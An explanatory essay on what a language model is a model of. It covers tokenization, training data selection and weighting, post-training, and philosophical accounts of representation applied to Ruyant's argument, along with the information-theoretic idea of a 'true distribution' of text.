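# What a Language Model Represents: Its Intended Object and Its Training Data

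## Language models, training corpora and three senses of "represent"

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it returns a probability for each word that could come next. Today's chatbots are built around large language models, which are neural networks with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. Developers fit these numbers to trillions of words of text.

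A climate model is a model of the climate. A language model is presumably a model of language, but the name doesn't specify whose language or from what period. Perhaps it models only the text that its developers managed to collect. The answer matters because people use a model to draw conclusions about the thing it models, which this report calls its target. To ask what a language model's target is, one needs to know what the model computes and how developers make it.

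### What a language model computes

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, most tokens are roughly words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. They link the close match between tokens and English words to the heavy use of English in training.

Their example of a prediction starts from the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If "all" comes next, the model takes the longer string as its new context and gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The probability that the text goes on "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication works for a text of any length:

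P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it, so a system that only predicts the next token also assigns a probability to every whole text.

A language model is a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens, so the probabilities of those strings must add up to one. This requires an end-of-text symbol that is certain to appear eventually. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a coin-toss example that fails this condition. If the first toss is heads, every later toss is heads and the sequence never ends. If it is tails, each later step either repeats tails or ends the sequence, with equal probability. The probabilities at each step are valid, but only half of the total probability falls on sequences that end.

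The probabilities come from a corpus, a collection of texts. In the simplest models they are calculated directly from counts. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) works through a model that predicts each word from only the word before it, using 9,332 sentences that people addressed to an automatic restaurant guide in Berkeley, California. Multiplying five such probabilities gives "I want English food" a probability of about 0.000031. Some of the numbers in this model reflect English grammar, such as the high probability of a verb after "to". Others reflect the people who used the guide. For example, "Chinese" is about six times as probable as "English" after "want". One can ask whether even this small model is a model of English, of restaurant enquiries or of those 9,332 sentences.

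### From collected text to a chatbot

Developers of large models begin by collecting text. Jurafsky and Martin report that, for openly documented models, most of it comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's series of snapshots of the web, and that developers add more carefully chosen material such as Wikipedia and books. Developers then remove duplicate pages, repeated menus and notices, adult content, and text that an automatic classifier marks as toxic. These classifiers often wrongly flag harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English.

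Filtering can remove most of the text that developers collect. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, describes the process for OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The developers took a web crawl already cleared of duplicates and obvious junk, scored its pages with a quality classifier and kept the top 10 percent. They added six other sources, including academic papers, encyclopedia articles and computer code.

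Developers then weight the sources, deciding how much of the training data to draw from each. They can repeat a small source or use only a small part of a large one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the successor to OLMo 2, gives an example from an extra stage late in the training of its base model. The developers drew about 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2.19 trillion. They used nearly all of one set of machine-written mathematics texts, so its share rose from about 0.04 percent of the pool to 0.9 percent of the tokens used in that stage. The training distribution is the distribution of texts used in training, after selection, filtering and weighting. Its probabilities can be very different from those on the web.

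Training starts with pretraining, in which the network predicts each token in the text from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the network to make that token more probable in that context. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a base model.

A base model continues text, and the continuation may not be an answer. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce two failures from early work on GPT, OpenAI's series of models. When asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. When asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued the sentence in English, writing that the small dog crossed the road. Both are reasonable predictions of text, because lists of similar exercises are common and "The small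 dog" is a plausible start to an English sentence.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on examples of instructions with good responses. The model still predicts tokens, but training scores only its predictions of the response. In preference alignment, developers use pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as preferred by a person or another model. Training makes the preferred response more probable and the other less probable. The preferred response need not be good, and in one of the textbook's examples, about whether ketchup is a smoothie, it is false. A last stage uses tasks such as mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer and reward a correct one.

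Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training data affects models' behaviour, followed the Olmo 3 post-training recipe without its final stage, using 2.1 million examples of instructions and responses and then 150,000 preference pairs. By comparison, OLMo 2's developers pretrained their largest model on 6 trillion tokens.

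When someone uses the finished assistant, the network outputs only probabilities, and a separate procedure picks each token. If the procedure always picks the most probable token, "So long and thanks for" will always continue with "all". If it picks at random according to the probabilities, "all" will come up 44% of the time. A setting called temperature controls how often the procedure picks less probable tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the context and runs the network again, and repeats this until a special token marks the end of the response. The context usually also contains instructions, hidden from the user, from the company that runs the service.

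"The model" can mean at least two things. A base model is a network fitted to a training distribution. An assistant is the same network after further training to produce desired responses. A claim about what one is a model of may be false of the other.

### Where the term came from

The people who first did this kind of work were studying probability and communication, not trying to describe a language. In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov counted vowels and consonants in the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. He found 1,104 pairs of adjacent vowels, where independent letters would have produced about 3,731 (Hayes, 2013, *First Links in the Markov Chain*). The count grew out of a dispute about probability theory, in which Markov had shown that the law of large numbers can hold for events that depend on one another. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon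 (1948) treated written English as a source that emits one symbol after another with certain probabilities, and set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, Jelinek (2009) recalls that the speech recognition group he led at IBM in the 1970s coined the phrase "language model" for one component of a recogniser. The language model estimated how probable a string of words was without using the sound recording, and the acoustic model estimated how probable the recording was given those words. The recogniser searched for the words that maximised the product of the two probabilities. In another short text, Jelinek described the language model's probability as the chance that the user of the system "will wish to utter" those words.

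The group first took its test sentences from an artificial grammar. The grammar's probabilities were fixed in advance, so the group knew them exactly, and the language model was identical to what it modelled. Around 1978 the group moved on to sentences from IBM's office correspondence, for which it had no grammar. A linguist on the team promised to write a small one but never did, and the engineers instead counted three-word sequences in the correspondence.

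They thought this crude and would have liked to include more grammar. They also used the term broadly, according to Jurafsky and Martin, to cover every influence on which words come next, including grammar, meaning and the character of the speaker. But they built a tool for reducing transcription errors, not a theory of language. In *Two Decades of Statistical Language Modeling*, Rosenfeld (2000) remarked that the most popular models made no use of the fact that their material was language, and would have treated "a sequence of arbitrary symbols" the same way.

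### Three senses of "represent"

People say that language models represent things, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In one sense, a model represents a target by standing for it, as a map stands for a territory. Resnik (2025) uses this sense in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* when he defines a language model as a probability distribution that someone creates to approximate another, the distribution of the language. We can judge whether such a model is accurate only if we know its target.

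Another sense is encoding. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, and tokens with similar meanings get similar lists. For example, the list for "sweet" is closer to the list for "honey" than to the list for "fried". Jurafsky and Martin also describe studies that found network components that link a direct object to its verb, or "her" to the woman it refers to. When researchers say that such a network represents syntax, they mean that its internal states carry information about syntax. This does not settle what the whole network is a model of.

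In the remaining sense, used in sampling and politics, a parliament or survey represents a population if it includes the population's groups in fair proportion. In the abstract of *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) trace some harms to training corpora that "overrepresent some social identities". They also describe how language models "learn to represent language", without noting that this use of "represent" has nothing to do with fair proportions.

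Suppose a developer trains a model on newspapers and nothing else. Does it represent English?

How well a language model represents a target, in the sense of standing for it, depends on the target, even when the model and its corpus stay the same. A model trained on newspapers may be excellent for newspaper prose but will probably be poor for the way people talk on the telephone. Rosenfeld reported that a model trained on Dow Jones newswire had twice the perplexity on Associated Press newswire from the same period. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing among, so lower is better.) For modelling casual telephone conversations, 2 million words of transcribed calls were much more useful than 140 million words of broadcast news. These models were small by present standards, and a large network might well be less affected by the change of material,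 but how well it represents a target would still depend on the target.

What the network encodes is a separate matter. Newspaper and telephone sentences both have subjects and objects, so a network that predicts telephone talk badly could still encode much of the grammar that callers use.

In the sense of inclusion, the corpus represents journalists and the people they quote, but leaves out most speakers of English. This is not a flaw in a model of newspaper prose, because newspaper prose leaves them out too. Adding texts by people from every region and occupation, in proportion to their numbers, would make the corpus more representative of English speakers but would probably make the model of newspaper prose worse.

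### The candidate targets

Jelinek's target, the words that a user is about to speak, suits a dictation machine. It hardly suits a network trained on the web, and there are at least six other candidates:

- The target is the training corpus, so that the model is a kind of statistical summary of the particular texts its developers used.
- The target is a "true distribution" of text, an underlying set of probabilities from which the corpus is supposed to be a very large sample.
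- The target is a variety of language, meaning the language of a particular community, situation and period, such as edited British news prose of the 2010s.
- The target is a whole language, such as English or Chinese, with all its varieties.
- The target is human linguistic ability, the knowledge or mental processes that enable people to speak and write as they do.
- The target, at least for an assistant, is a class of responses that its makers approve, whether or not any person would have written them.

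## What makes a model a model of one thing rather than another

Choosing among these candidates requires a rule for what makes something a model of its target. Philosophers of science have argued over such rules for decades, mostly with examples from physics, biology and engineering. In *Scientific Representation*, Suárez shows why we need the rule before we can judge accuracy. His example is a line drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge in Edinburgh, which gets the arrangement of the girders right but might be badly wrong if the same lines represented the forces on a telegraph wire.

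In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, the philosopher Ruyant sorts the rules for what a model represents into three families and applies each to language models. In the first, a model's target is whatever the model resembles in structure. In the second, the target is whatever the user means the model to represent. In the third, the target is whatever a community's norms make it proper to use the model for.

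Three cases help to test them. In the first, a map of Lisbon puts several streets in the wrong place. This is misrepresentation, because it is still a map of Lisbon but contains errors. In the second, a tourist uses a good map of Lisbon to try to find her way around Brussels. The map doesn't misrepresent Brussels, because it isn't a map of Brussels. Ruyant, whose example this is, calls it misuse. The third case is the simple pendulum, the textbook model of a weight swinging on a string. Physicists apply it to any pendulum they like, including ones that nobody has built yet.

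### Similarity of structure

The simplest version of the similarity view says that a model represents whatever has the same structure as the model. A structure is a set of objects together with the relations among them. Two structures are the same, or isomorphic, if their objects pair off one to one so that a relation holds among objects in one structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds among their partners in the other. A metro map has the same structure as a metro line if each dot pairs with one station and neighbouring dots pair with neighbouring stations. This view explains how people can learn from models. For example, someone who counts four dots between the university and the opera on the map can conclude that there are four stations between them on the line.

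The streets on the bad map of Lisbon don't match Lisbon's, so by this rule it isn't a map of Lisbon at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016), by Roman Frigg and James Nguyen, makes the general objection that the rule cannot distinguish a misrepresentation from something that does not represent. One can loosen the rule to require only some degree of similarity in the respects that matter. Weisberg, in *Getting Serious about Similarity*, draws on the psychologist Amos Tversky's work to analyze such similarity as a weighted comparison of features. A map with a few misplaced streets would still score well for Lisbon. But a map drawn from hearsay might score no better for Lisbon than for Porto, and it would still be a map of Lisbon.

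Some philosophers accept the consequence and say that "represent" is a success term, meaning that something represents its target only if it represents it well. In *Two senses of representation in science*, Ruyant (2024) doubts that anyone uses the word this way. Ptolemy's model of the solar system is worse than Copernicus's, but it is hardly less of a representation.

With the tourist in Brussels the rule does better. The map does not match the streets of Brussels, so it does not represent them, whatever the tourist thinks. The pendulum gives a mixed result. Similarity explains how a single model can be about every pendulum, since they all share the structure, but so do other things. A pendulum swinging through small angles obeys

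x″ = −ω²x

where x is the displacement of the weight, x″ is its acceleration, and ω² is the acceleration due to gravity divided by the length of the string. A circuit made of a coil and a capacitor obeys the same equation, with x as the charge on the capacitor and a different constant. So do a weight on a spring and, roughly, a molecule of two atoms. By structure alone, the pendulum model is as much a model of the circuit as of a grandfather clock.

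Similarity also doesn't explain why representation runs in one direction. If a map resembles Lisbon, then Lisbon resembles the map, but Lisbon does not represent the map. And a physical thing has no single structure for a model to match, so somebody has to choose one. The bridge in Suárez's example has one structure if we count its beams as the objects and another if we count the points where beams cross.

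### What the user intends

Toon (2012), in *Similarity and Scientific Representation*, calls Ronald Giere the leading proponent of the similarity view. Yet Giere (2004), in *How Models Are Used to Represent Reality*, denies that a model represents something by being similar to it. He writes that anything is similar to anything else in countless respects, and that it is "the scientist using the model who is doing the representing". His formula is that a scientist S uses X to represent W, some part of the world, for purposes P. On this account, similarity is something the scientist claims. When James Watson used a tin and cardboard model to represent DNA, he claimed a similarity in shape, not in material.

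This account explains how an inaccurate map of Lisbon can still be a map of Lisbon. Its user claims that the city's streets run as the map shows them, and the claim is false. That claim, rather than similarity, now determines what the map represents. Similarity determines only whether the claim is true.

One could then drop the similarity requirement altogether. Callender and Cohen, in *There Is No Special Problem About Scientific Representation*, treat models as a case of representation in general. On their view, a salt shaker represents Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. Whether the shaker is useful for learning about Madagascar is a separate, practical question.

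Many philosophers find this too permissive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frigg and Nguyen describe their own account, DEKI, which is named after the initials of its four conditions. The model must denote the target and exemplify certain properties, as a paint sample exemplifies its colour. It must also come with a key that links those properties to others, and impute at least one of these others to the target. On a map of the London Underground, the key links colours to lines, so a passenger can infer from a red stretch that it is part of the Central line, but nothing about the colour of the tunnel.

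Ruyant counts DEKI among the intention views, and he thinks that all of them get the Brussels case wrong. The tourist means her map to show Brussels. If her intention determines what the map represents, then it represents Brussels, only badly. But she has made a different mistake from a mapmaker who misplaces a street, and correcting the map wouldn't help her. Suárez also distinguishes these mistakes in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, where he calls the mapmaker's kind inaccuracy and the tourist's kind mistargeting.

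Ruyant also objects that no user can have every pendulum in mind, though the pendulum model is about all of them. This objection seems less serious, because people can talk about tigers in general without having encountered every tiger.

### Norms of use

Boesch (2016), in *There Is A Special Problem of Scientific Representation*, argues against Callender and Cohen that scientists collectively license a model to represent its target through how they develop, receive and use the model. His example is the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of equations for the numbers of predators and prey. Vito Volterra used it to explain why predatory fish in the Adriatic became more common when fishing declined during the First World War. Alfred Lotka derived it from a very general scheme that he also applied to chemistry. Ecologists now use it for predators and prey of all kinds, and a lone scientist could not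 change what it represents by declaring that it represents genetic drift.

Norms explain all three test cases. The bad map is still a map of Lisbon because Lisbon is the proper place to use it, however inaccurate it is. The tourist breaks the norm by using a map in the wrong place. The licence to use the pendulum model covers pendulums in general, and using it for circuits would require a separate licence.

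The user's intention still matters. In his 2024 paper, Ruyant separates two senses of "represent", by analogy with the difference between what a speaker means by a word and what the word means. A map of Mexico City that someone uses in New York represents New York for that person on that occasion, though in general it represents Mexico City.

Ruyant deliberately leaves open what makes a use appropriate. Suárez leaves a similar gap. He requires that a model's "representational force" point to the target and that the model allow competent, informed people to draw specific conclusions about the target, but he does not say how many members of a community it takes to fix that force. This gap matters for language models because people disagree about what they are for, whereas everyone agrees what city maps are for.

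### Ruyant's argument about language models

Ruyant treats a language model as he would treat a map, as something people use to draw conclusions about something else. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Similarity of structure, the intentions of users or norms of use determine what a language model represents.
2. Similarity does not determine it, because ordinary users exploit much more than any structure the model shares with a language.
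3. A similarity that users merely postulate does not determine it either, because nobody can say in what respects the network is supposed to resemble a language.
4. Nor does the way users interpret the output, because some of them take it to describe the world, and this is misuse.
5. So norms determine the target, and the makers of language models set the norms when they select text and fine-tune the network.

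He concludes that each language model represents a class of text that its makers count as appropriate.

**Similarity.** Someone who thinks that a language model represents English by sharing its structure must assume that English is a well-defined entity with a structure of its own, that the training data is representative of English, that training extracts the structure from the data, and that this structure is what people exploit when they use the model.

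Ruyant takes the structure of a language to be the set of norms, such as those of grammar and meaning, that a competent speaker has absorbed. He isn't sure such a structure exists, since it is hard to separate knowledge of a word from knowledge of the world. He also has doubts about the data. Some tokens match no unit of the language. Certain models, for example, split "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired". Developers who use Wikipedia as a standard of quality, or remove insults and sexual content, apply an idea of what the language should be like. The data also contain far more than language. A model can list the planets, add that astronomers stopped counting Pluto as one in 2006, and supply a mnemonic for the rest, but none of this is part of the meaning of "planet".

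Ruyant is more hopeful about training. He cites 2020 research by Manning and colleagues on BERT, an early model that fills in missing words. They found that distances between words inside the network matched distances in the tree diagrams linguists draw of sentences. Ruyant accepts that language models, or parts of them, plausibly share some of the structure of a language.

His case therefore rests on use. People who ask a chatbot for a recipe or a cover letter exploit facts, habits of style and rules about being helpful, with grammar only in the background. This is a good objection to calling a whole assistant a model of English, but it has less force against a linguist who uses the network to study syntax, because she does exploit the shared structure. The extra material does not disqualify the network as a model either. Ladyman and Nefdt, who defend a qualified yes in *Are AI language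 models scientific models of language?*, point out that scientific models often have surplus structure, meaning parts that represent nothing.

Even if users need only postulate a similarity between a model and its target, whether or not it holds, Ruyant argues that they must say what the similarity consists in. He thinks users of a language model can't do this, because nobody can match its billions of parameters with points of grammar. He contrasts this with the US Army Corps of Engineers' hydraulic scale model of San Francisco Bay. Its users may not know the laws of fluid mechanics, but they know that the water in the model should flow as the water in the bay does.

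But a language model's probabilities for the next word correspond to the flow of water. A user can postulate that these probabilities match how often each word comes next in some body of text, and can test this without looking inside the network, as Rosenfeld did with newswire and telephone calls. Ladyman and Nefdt make the general point that a model can represent a phenomenon without representing the mechanism behind it. Kepler's model of the solar system, for example, describes the motions of the planets but leaves out the forces. Opacity is therefore a problem for the claim that a network works as a language does, but not for the claim that its outputs follow the statistics of some body of text.

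Ruyant next considers what a model's input and output text stands for. Given "Venus is a", a model returns "planet", which might stand for a type of astronomical object or for an English word that people can use to talk about such objects. He thinks it stands for the word, and gives three reasons, which he admits are debatable.

Many tokens are fragments of words. A fragment such as "ired" can stand for part of a word, but it doesn't stand for part of anything in the world. The same is true of the letter P, yet sentences made of letters are about planets. Fragments show that a single token need not denote a thing, but they don't show that whole sentences aren't about anything.

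He also argues that because a network trained on data about molecules represents molecules, one trained on texts represents something linguistic. Anyone who wanted a model of the world, he says, would have trained it on data from the world. But a model's target is often different from its data. An economic historian who estimates medieval grain prices from merchants' ledgers has a model of prices, even though she has seen only ledgers. Texts are records too, and they are the only records of much that people want to know. Ruyant sets aside networks that also learn from photographs and sound recordings, for which his argument is even weaker.

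The remaining reason is that makers call these systems models of language, and if their intentions matter, so does the name they chose. Ruyant adds that the systems are trained quite differently from human speakers, on vastly more text and without senses. That difference is real, but the name is weak evidence, because Jelinek's group coined it for speech recognition and the companies that inherited it sell their products as assistants.

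**The makers' norms.** If the output stands for words, a user who takes it as a statement about Venus makes the same kind of mistake as the tourist in Brussels. Intention views don't allow for this kind of mistake, so Ruyant turns to norms. Strictly, a language model's output is about what could come next after a given text. He reads this "could" as normative, meaning that the makers' standards determine what could come next. The makers apply rather general standards when they clean the data and much more specific ones in post-training. The target is then "a certain class of appropriate linguistic production", an artificial class in which grammar mixes with facts, manners and morals.

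This fits an assistant much better than a base model, whose makers' standards show only in the text they selected. It fits Jelinek's dictation system even less well, since its makers wanted the user's next words, whether or not those words were appropriate. The conclusion depends on what companies now do with language models, and someone who built one for a different purpose could give it a different target.

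### Facts inside the network

Could evidence from inside the networks overturn the claim that they represent only text? Ladyman and Nefdt discuss experiments in which researchers identify which parts of a network carry which grammatical features by altering the activity of particular parts and watching how the output changes. The philosopher Raphaël Millière, whom they quote, thinks such interventions go a long way towards establishing that language models represent syntax. Suppose the same kind of experiment showed that a network encodes the locations of cities. If researchers moved the encoded location of Lisbon a thousand miles east, the model's answers about distances, neighbouring countries and flight times would all change to match.

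On a similarity view, this would be strong evidence that the network is, among other things, a model of geography. It would share a structure with the map of Europe, and people would exploit that structure whenever they asked it for directions. Ruyant rejects language as the target because ordinary users exploit so much else, but the same test supports fairly well the view that the target is the world.

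The experiment would not settle the matter, though, because a network may need to encode facts to predict text. A network built to predict tomorrow's front page would have to encode a good deal about politics and football, but it would still be a model of front pages. The finding would matter even less on a norm view. What a network encodes may explain why people came to use it in a certain way, but for Ruyant only the norm makes it a representation of anything.

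So his conclusion still holds, but he is wrong to infer from it that invented facts are no defect in a language model because nobody designed it to be accurate about the world. He includes factual constraints among the standards that define appropriate text. If the makers' standards require true answers, an invented fact is a failure by those standards, even in a model that represents only text.

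This also makes the dispute smaller than it looks. Ruyant allows that people can draw conclusions about the world from conclusions about language. Someone who asks about Pluto can infer from the output what the makers would approve, and infer from that what Pluto is like. How far she should trust the answer depends on how well the model matches the makers' standards and how well those standards track the truth. The standards can track the truth very well in mathematics, where makers can have a program check the answers during training.

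### Whose norms?

If makers at two different companies disagree about what is appropriate, their models have different targets, which is not a problem. Disagreement inside a company is more awkward. The engineers who write the filters, the staff who write the guidelines and the people who rate the answers may each have their own idea of a good reply, and the network learns some mixture of these. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the preferred answer about ketchup was false. Whether that answer belongs to the class of appropriate text depends on whether the person who preferred it counts as one of the makers.

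The class must be what the makers would approve if they looked. If it were whatever the network has learnt, the model could never misrepresent its target, and Ruyant says that language models may always misrepresent theirs. Where the makers would disagree, the boundaries of the class are vague, but a model can still represent it, just as a map can represent Lisbon, whose boundaries are also vague. Boesch counts disagreement about how to use a model as part of the practice that licenses it.

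Users are a bigger problem for Ruyant, because he recognises institutions and entrenched usage, as well as makers, as sources of norms. He thinks usage largely supports his view, since many people use language models to work on texts and converse with them only in a "playful or instrumental way", but he offers no figures. If most people instead ask chatbots about the world and take the replies as answers, he could reply that majority use doesn't determine the norm, just as a map of Lisbon would not become a map of Brussels if most of its buyers used it in Brussels.

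Still, communities do change what a model is for. Ruyant (2024) himself uses Volterra's fish model to show that a model's creator need not have intended its present target. Boesch gives a literary example. When a student asked Flannery O'Connor about the significance of a character's hat, she answered that it was to cover his head. Boesch thinks the hat may have a significance anyway if the literary community comes to accept one. If hospitals and employers install chatbots to answer questions about illness and payroll, and the makers sell them for that purpose, that seems enough to establish a norm about what the models are for.

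Ruyant objects that language models are untrustworthy in such roles. That may be an excellent reason to resist the norm, but it can't show that the norm does not exist, because on his own theory an entirely unreliable map is still a map if a community licenses it. His argument is more convincing as advice about what people should use language models for than as a finding about what the models already represent.

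### Conversation as fiction

If a chatbot's output represents a text, one may ask which text, since nobody has held that conversation. Ruyant answers that the conversation is imaginary, agreeing with Fintan Mallory, who argued in 2023 that chatbots are fictions. Mallory wanted to avoid both crediting language models with incredible mental powers and supposing that their users are massively deluded. On Mallory's view, as Ruyant reports it, the output is literally meaningless because no agent means anything by it, but it has a meaning within the fiction.

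The idea has a precedent in theories of scientific models. According to the philosopher Kendall Walton, fiction is a game of make-believe with props. If people walking in a forest agree to treat tree stumps as bears, anyone who spots a stump has to imagine spotting a bear. Toon and others regard models as props of this kind, with rules for what to imagine about a real system, such as a ball on a spring. For Ruyant, a chatbot's output is a prop for imagining how a conversation would go if the makers' norms were in force. Such fictions can become real, as when someone builds the bridge an engineer imagined or sends a generated letter as their own.

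The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Toon's theory covers what a model prescribes that people imagine, but not what they should conclude about the real system. Someone who imagines a doctor recommending a dose still has to decide whether to take it. Arnon Levy has proposed that users of scientific models treat what they imagine as partly true. This is little help with a chatbot unless the user knows which part is true.

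It is also doubtful that users are pretending. A traveller who asks a chatbot when the last train leaves, and then hurries to catch it, doesn't seem to be playing a game. Ruyant partly agrees, writing that prompts serve to make users believe they are conversing with an AI agent and that fine-tuning strengthens the delusion. He would prefer medical chatbots to present a fictional human doctor instead of an "AI doctor", so that patients notice the pretence. This suggests he thinks they miss it now. But Mallory's theory was supposed to do without deluded users, since people who knowingly play along aren't deluded. If users don't knowingly play along, the theory describes how they ought to take the output but leaves open how they do take it.

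Some uses involve real texts from the start. If a summary of an existing contract gives the wrong notice period, it is wrong about that contract. Language models also write programs that run before anyone has read them. Ruyant disapproves of giving models this much autonomy, but his account of how a fiction becomes real requires a person to adopt the text. Such a program can delete real files without anyone having to imagine anything.

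## The statistical target: the "true distribution" of text

Engineers usually treat a language as a set of probabilities, and take these to be the target that a language model approximates. They rarely ask what the proper use of a model is. If their account of the target is right, one can measure how well a model represents it, and the disputes about intentions and norms matter much less.

### A language as a probability distribution

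Formally, a language model is a probability distribution over all finite strings of tokens. This definition doesn't specify a target, so a program that favoured strings of random consonants would satisfy it as well as one that favoured English. Cotterell and colleagues note that one can break any such distribution into next-token probabilities, so a developer who decides to train a next-token predictor has not yet decided what it will model.

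For Resnik, the target is the language itself, which he treats as another probability distribution that the model's creator sets out to approximate. His view is close to the intention views, since the creator's goal determines the target. How good the model is then depends on its similarity to the target, which he measures by relative entropy, or divergence. This is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

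Divergence is easiest to understand as part of a larger quantity. Suppose a model gives an outcome x the probability q(x). The usual measure of how badly it predicted x is −log₂ q(x), in bits. An outcome with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and one with a probability of one quarter costs 2. If the outcomes really occur with probabilities p(x), the model's average cost is the cross-entropy:

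H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ q(x)

Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) splits this into two parts:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x) + Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

Cross-entropy is the sum of the entropy of the source, H(p), and the divergence of the model from the source, D(p‖q). The entropy is the loss that remains even for a model with exactly the right probabilities. The divergence is never negative.

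For example, a writer might choose between two words by tossing a fair coin, while a model gives the words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The entropy of the choice is 1 bit. The divergence is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.2), or about 0.32 bits, and the cross-entropy is 1.32 bits. The perplexity is 2 raised to the power of the cross-entropy, or 2.5. A perfect model of the coin toss would have a perplexity of 2.

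A developer sees only the total, which engineers call the loss. A loss of about 1.3 bits could come from this poor model of a fair choice, or from a perfect model of a three-way choice with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because the entropy of that choice is also about 1.3 bits. Since a source's entropy is the same for any model of it, the developer can tell which of two models is closer to the source, but not how far the better one is from it.

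### A sample in place of the distribution

All this assumes that somebody knows p. For a natural language nobody does, as Resnik acknowledges, and counting can't supply it. Most passages of more than a dozen or so words occur once or never in even an enormous collection, so their frequency there is a poor guide to their probability. Developers instead take a large body of text, add up the cost of each token given the ones before it, and divide by the number of tokens, N:

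loss = −(1/N) Σ log₂ q(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Resnik writes that "under usual assumptions" this can stand in for the real thing, given a very large sample assumed to come from the true distribution. The usual assumptions in information theory are that the source's probabilities don't change over time and that a single sample, if long enough, will show everything the source does. English satisfies neither very well, because its vocabulary changes every year and you can't learn how teenagers text from a million pages of court judgments.

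Developers also measure the loss on text they held back from training, since a network can get a very low loss on its training text by memorising it. A low loss on held-out text is better evidence that the network has learnt something general, but it is evidence only about the kind of text the developers held back.

### Mixture weights

Developers decide what share of training each source will supply, called its mixture weight, so the training text is not a random sample of English. Changing these weights also changes the probabilities the model is trained to match.

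Suppose a phrase is equally common in two sources. In one of them, a certain word comes next 60% of the time, and in the other, 10% of the time. If a developer takes 20% of the training text from the 60% source and 80% from the 10% source, the probability of the word after that phrase is

0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20

With the weights reversed, it is

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

A perfect model gives the word a probability of 20% for one mixture and 50% for the other. Both sources may consist of flawless English, so nobody can tell from a perfect score which mixture is "English".

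If we test the 20% model on the mixture where the right answer is 50%, we get the coin-toss example again. The model gives the word a 0.2 chance of coming next and a 0.8 chance of not, when the two are equally likely. Its loss is 1.32 bits, of which 0.32 is divergence, even though it has learnt its own training distribution perfectly.

The mixture weights matter less when the context identifies the source. Suppose the text before the phrase is 100 times as probable in the 60% source as in the other. By Bayes' rule, the model with the 20/80 mixture should then assign about 96% probability to the 60% source, which raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 58%. Under the 80/20 mixture, it rises from 50% to almost 60%. A good model can therefore distinguish sonnets from software manuals whatever their weights, and the developer's choice of weights has the most effect after short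 or ambiguous prompts.

A well-known historical case is GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) published its weights in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*:

| Source | Tokens collected | Share of collected text | Mixture weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages linked from Reddit) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% |
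| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% |

The developers gave extra weight to the sources they considered better. (The published weights add up to 101% because of rounding.) Training went through Wikipedia about three times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text. Pages that Reddit users had linked to were sampled at more than five times their share of the collection. Hardly anyone writes or reads English in these proportions, and the developers didn't choose them to match anyone's writing or reading.

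Experiments with newer corpora suggest that developers gain a great deal by choosing their text well. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public corpora and training recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025. At the scale of their main result, the newer corpora made training 12 times as compute-efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared the models on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks, because loss on one fixed dataset is not a fair measure for models trained on different data.

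Some of that gain may come from extracting the text of web pages more cleanly, which gives a better sample of the same thing. But developers also filter out pages that don't help. In practice, a filter that removes dull but genuine English counts as progress, even though it would make the sample worse if the target were English as people write it.

### Does a language have a true distribution?

Resnik often puts "true" in quotation marks, but the idea of a true distribution is defensible. Statisticians talk about the true average height of a population even if nobody has measured it. Similarly, a message picked at random from all those posted publicly in English on a given day has a definite probability of containing "nevertheless", even if nobody has calculated it. Some word frequencies are also similar across very different collections. For example, "the" is the most common word, or close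 to it, in nearly any large sample of written English. Models have also become better at predicting text that wasn't in their training data, which would be hard to explain if there were no regularities to learn.

But the regularities of English do not determine a single distribution. Somebody has to decide whose English counts, from which years and in what proportion. They must also decide whether a newspaper article with a million readers counts once or a million times, and how to count automatic delivery notices and private messages. Each decision changes the probability of a given sentence, and nothing in the grammar or vocabulary of English favours one decision over another. The comparison with average height fails here, because each person has one height and counts once.

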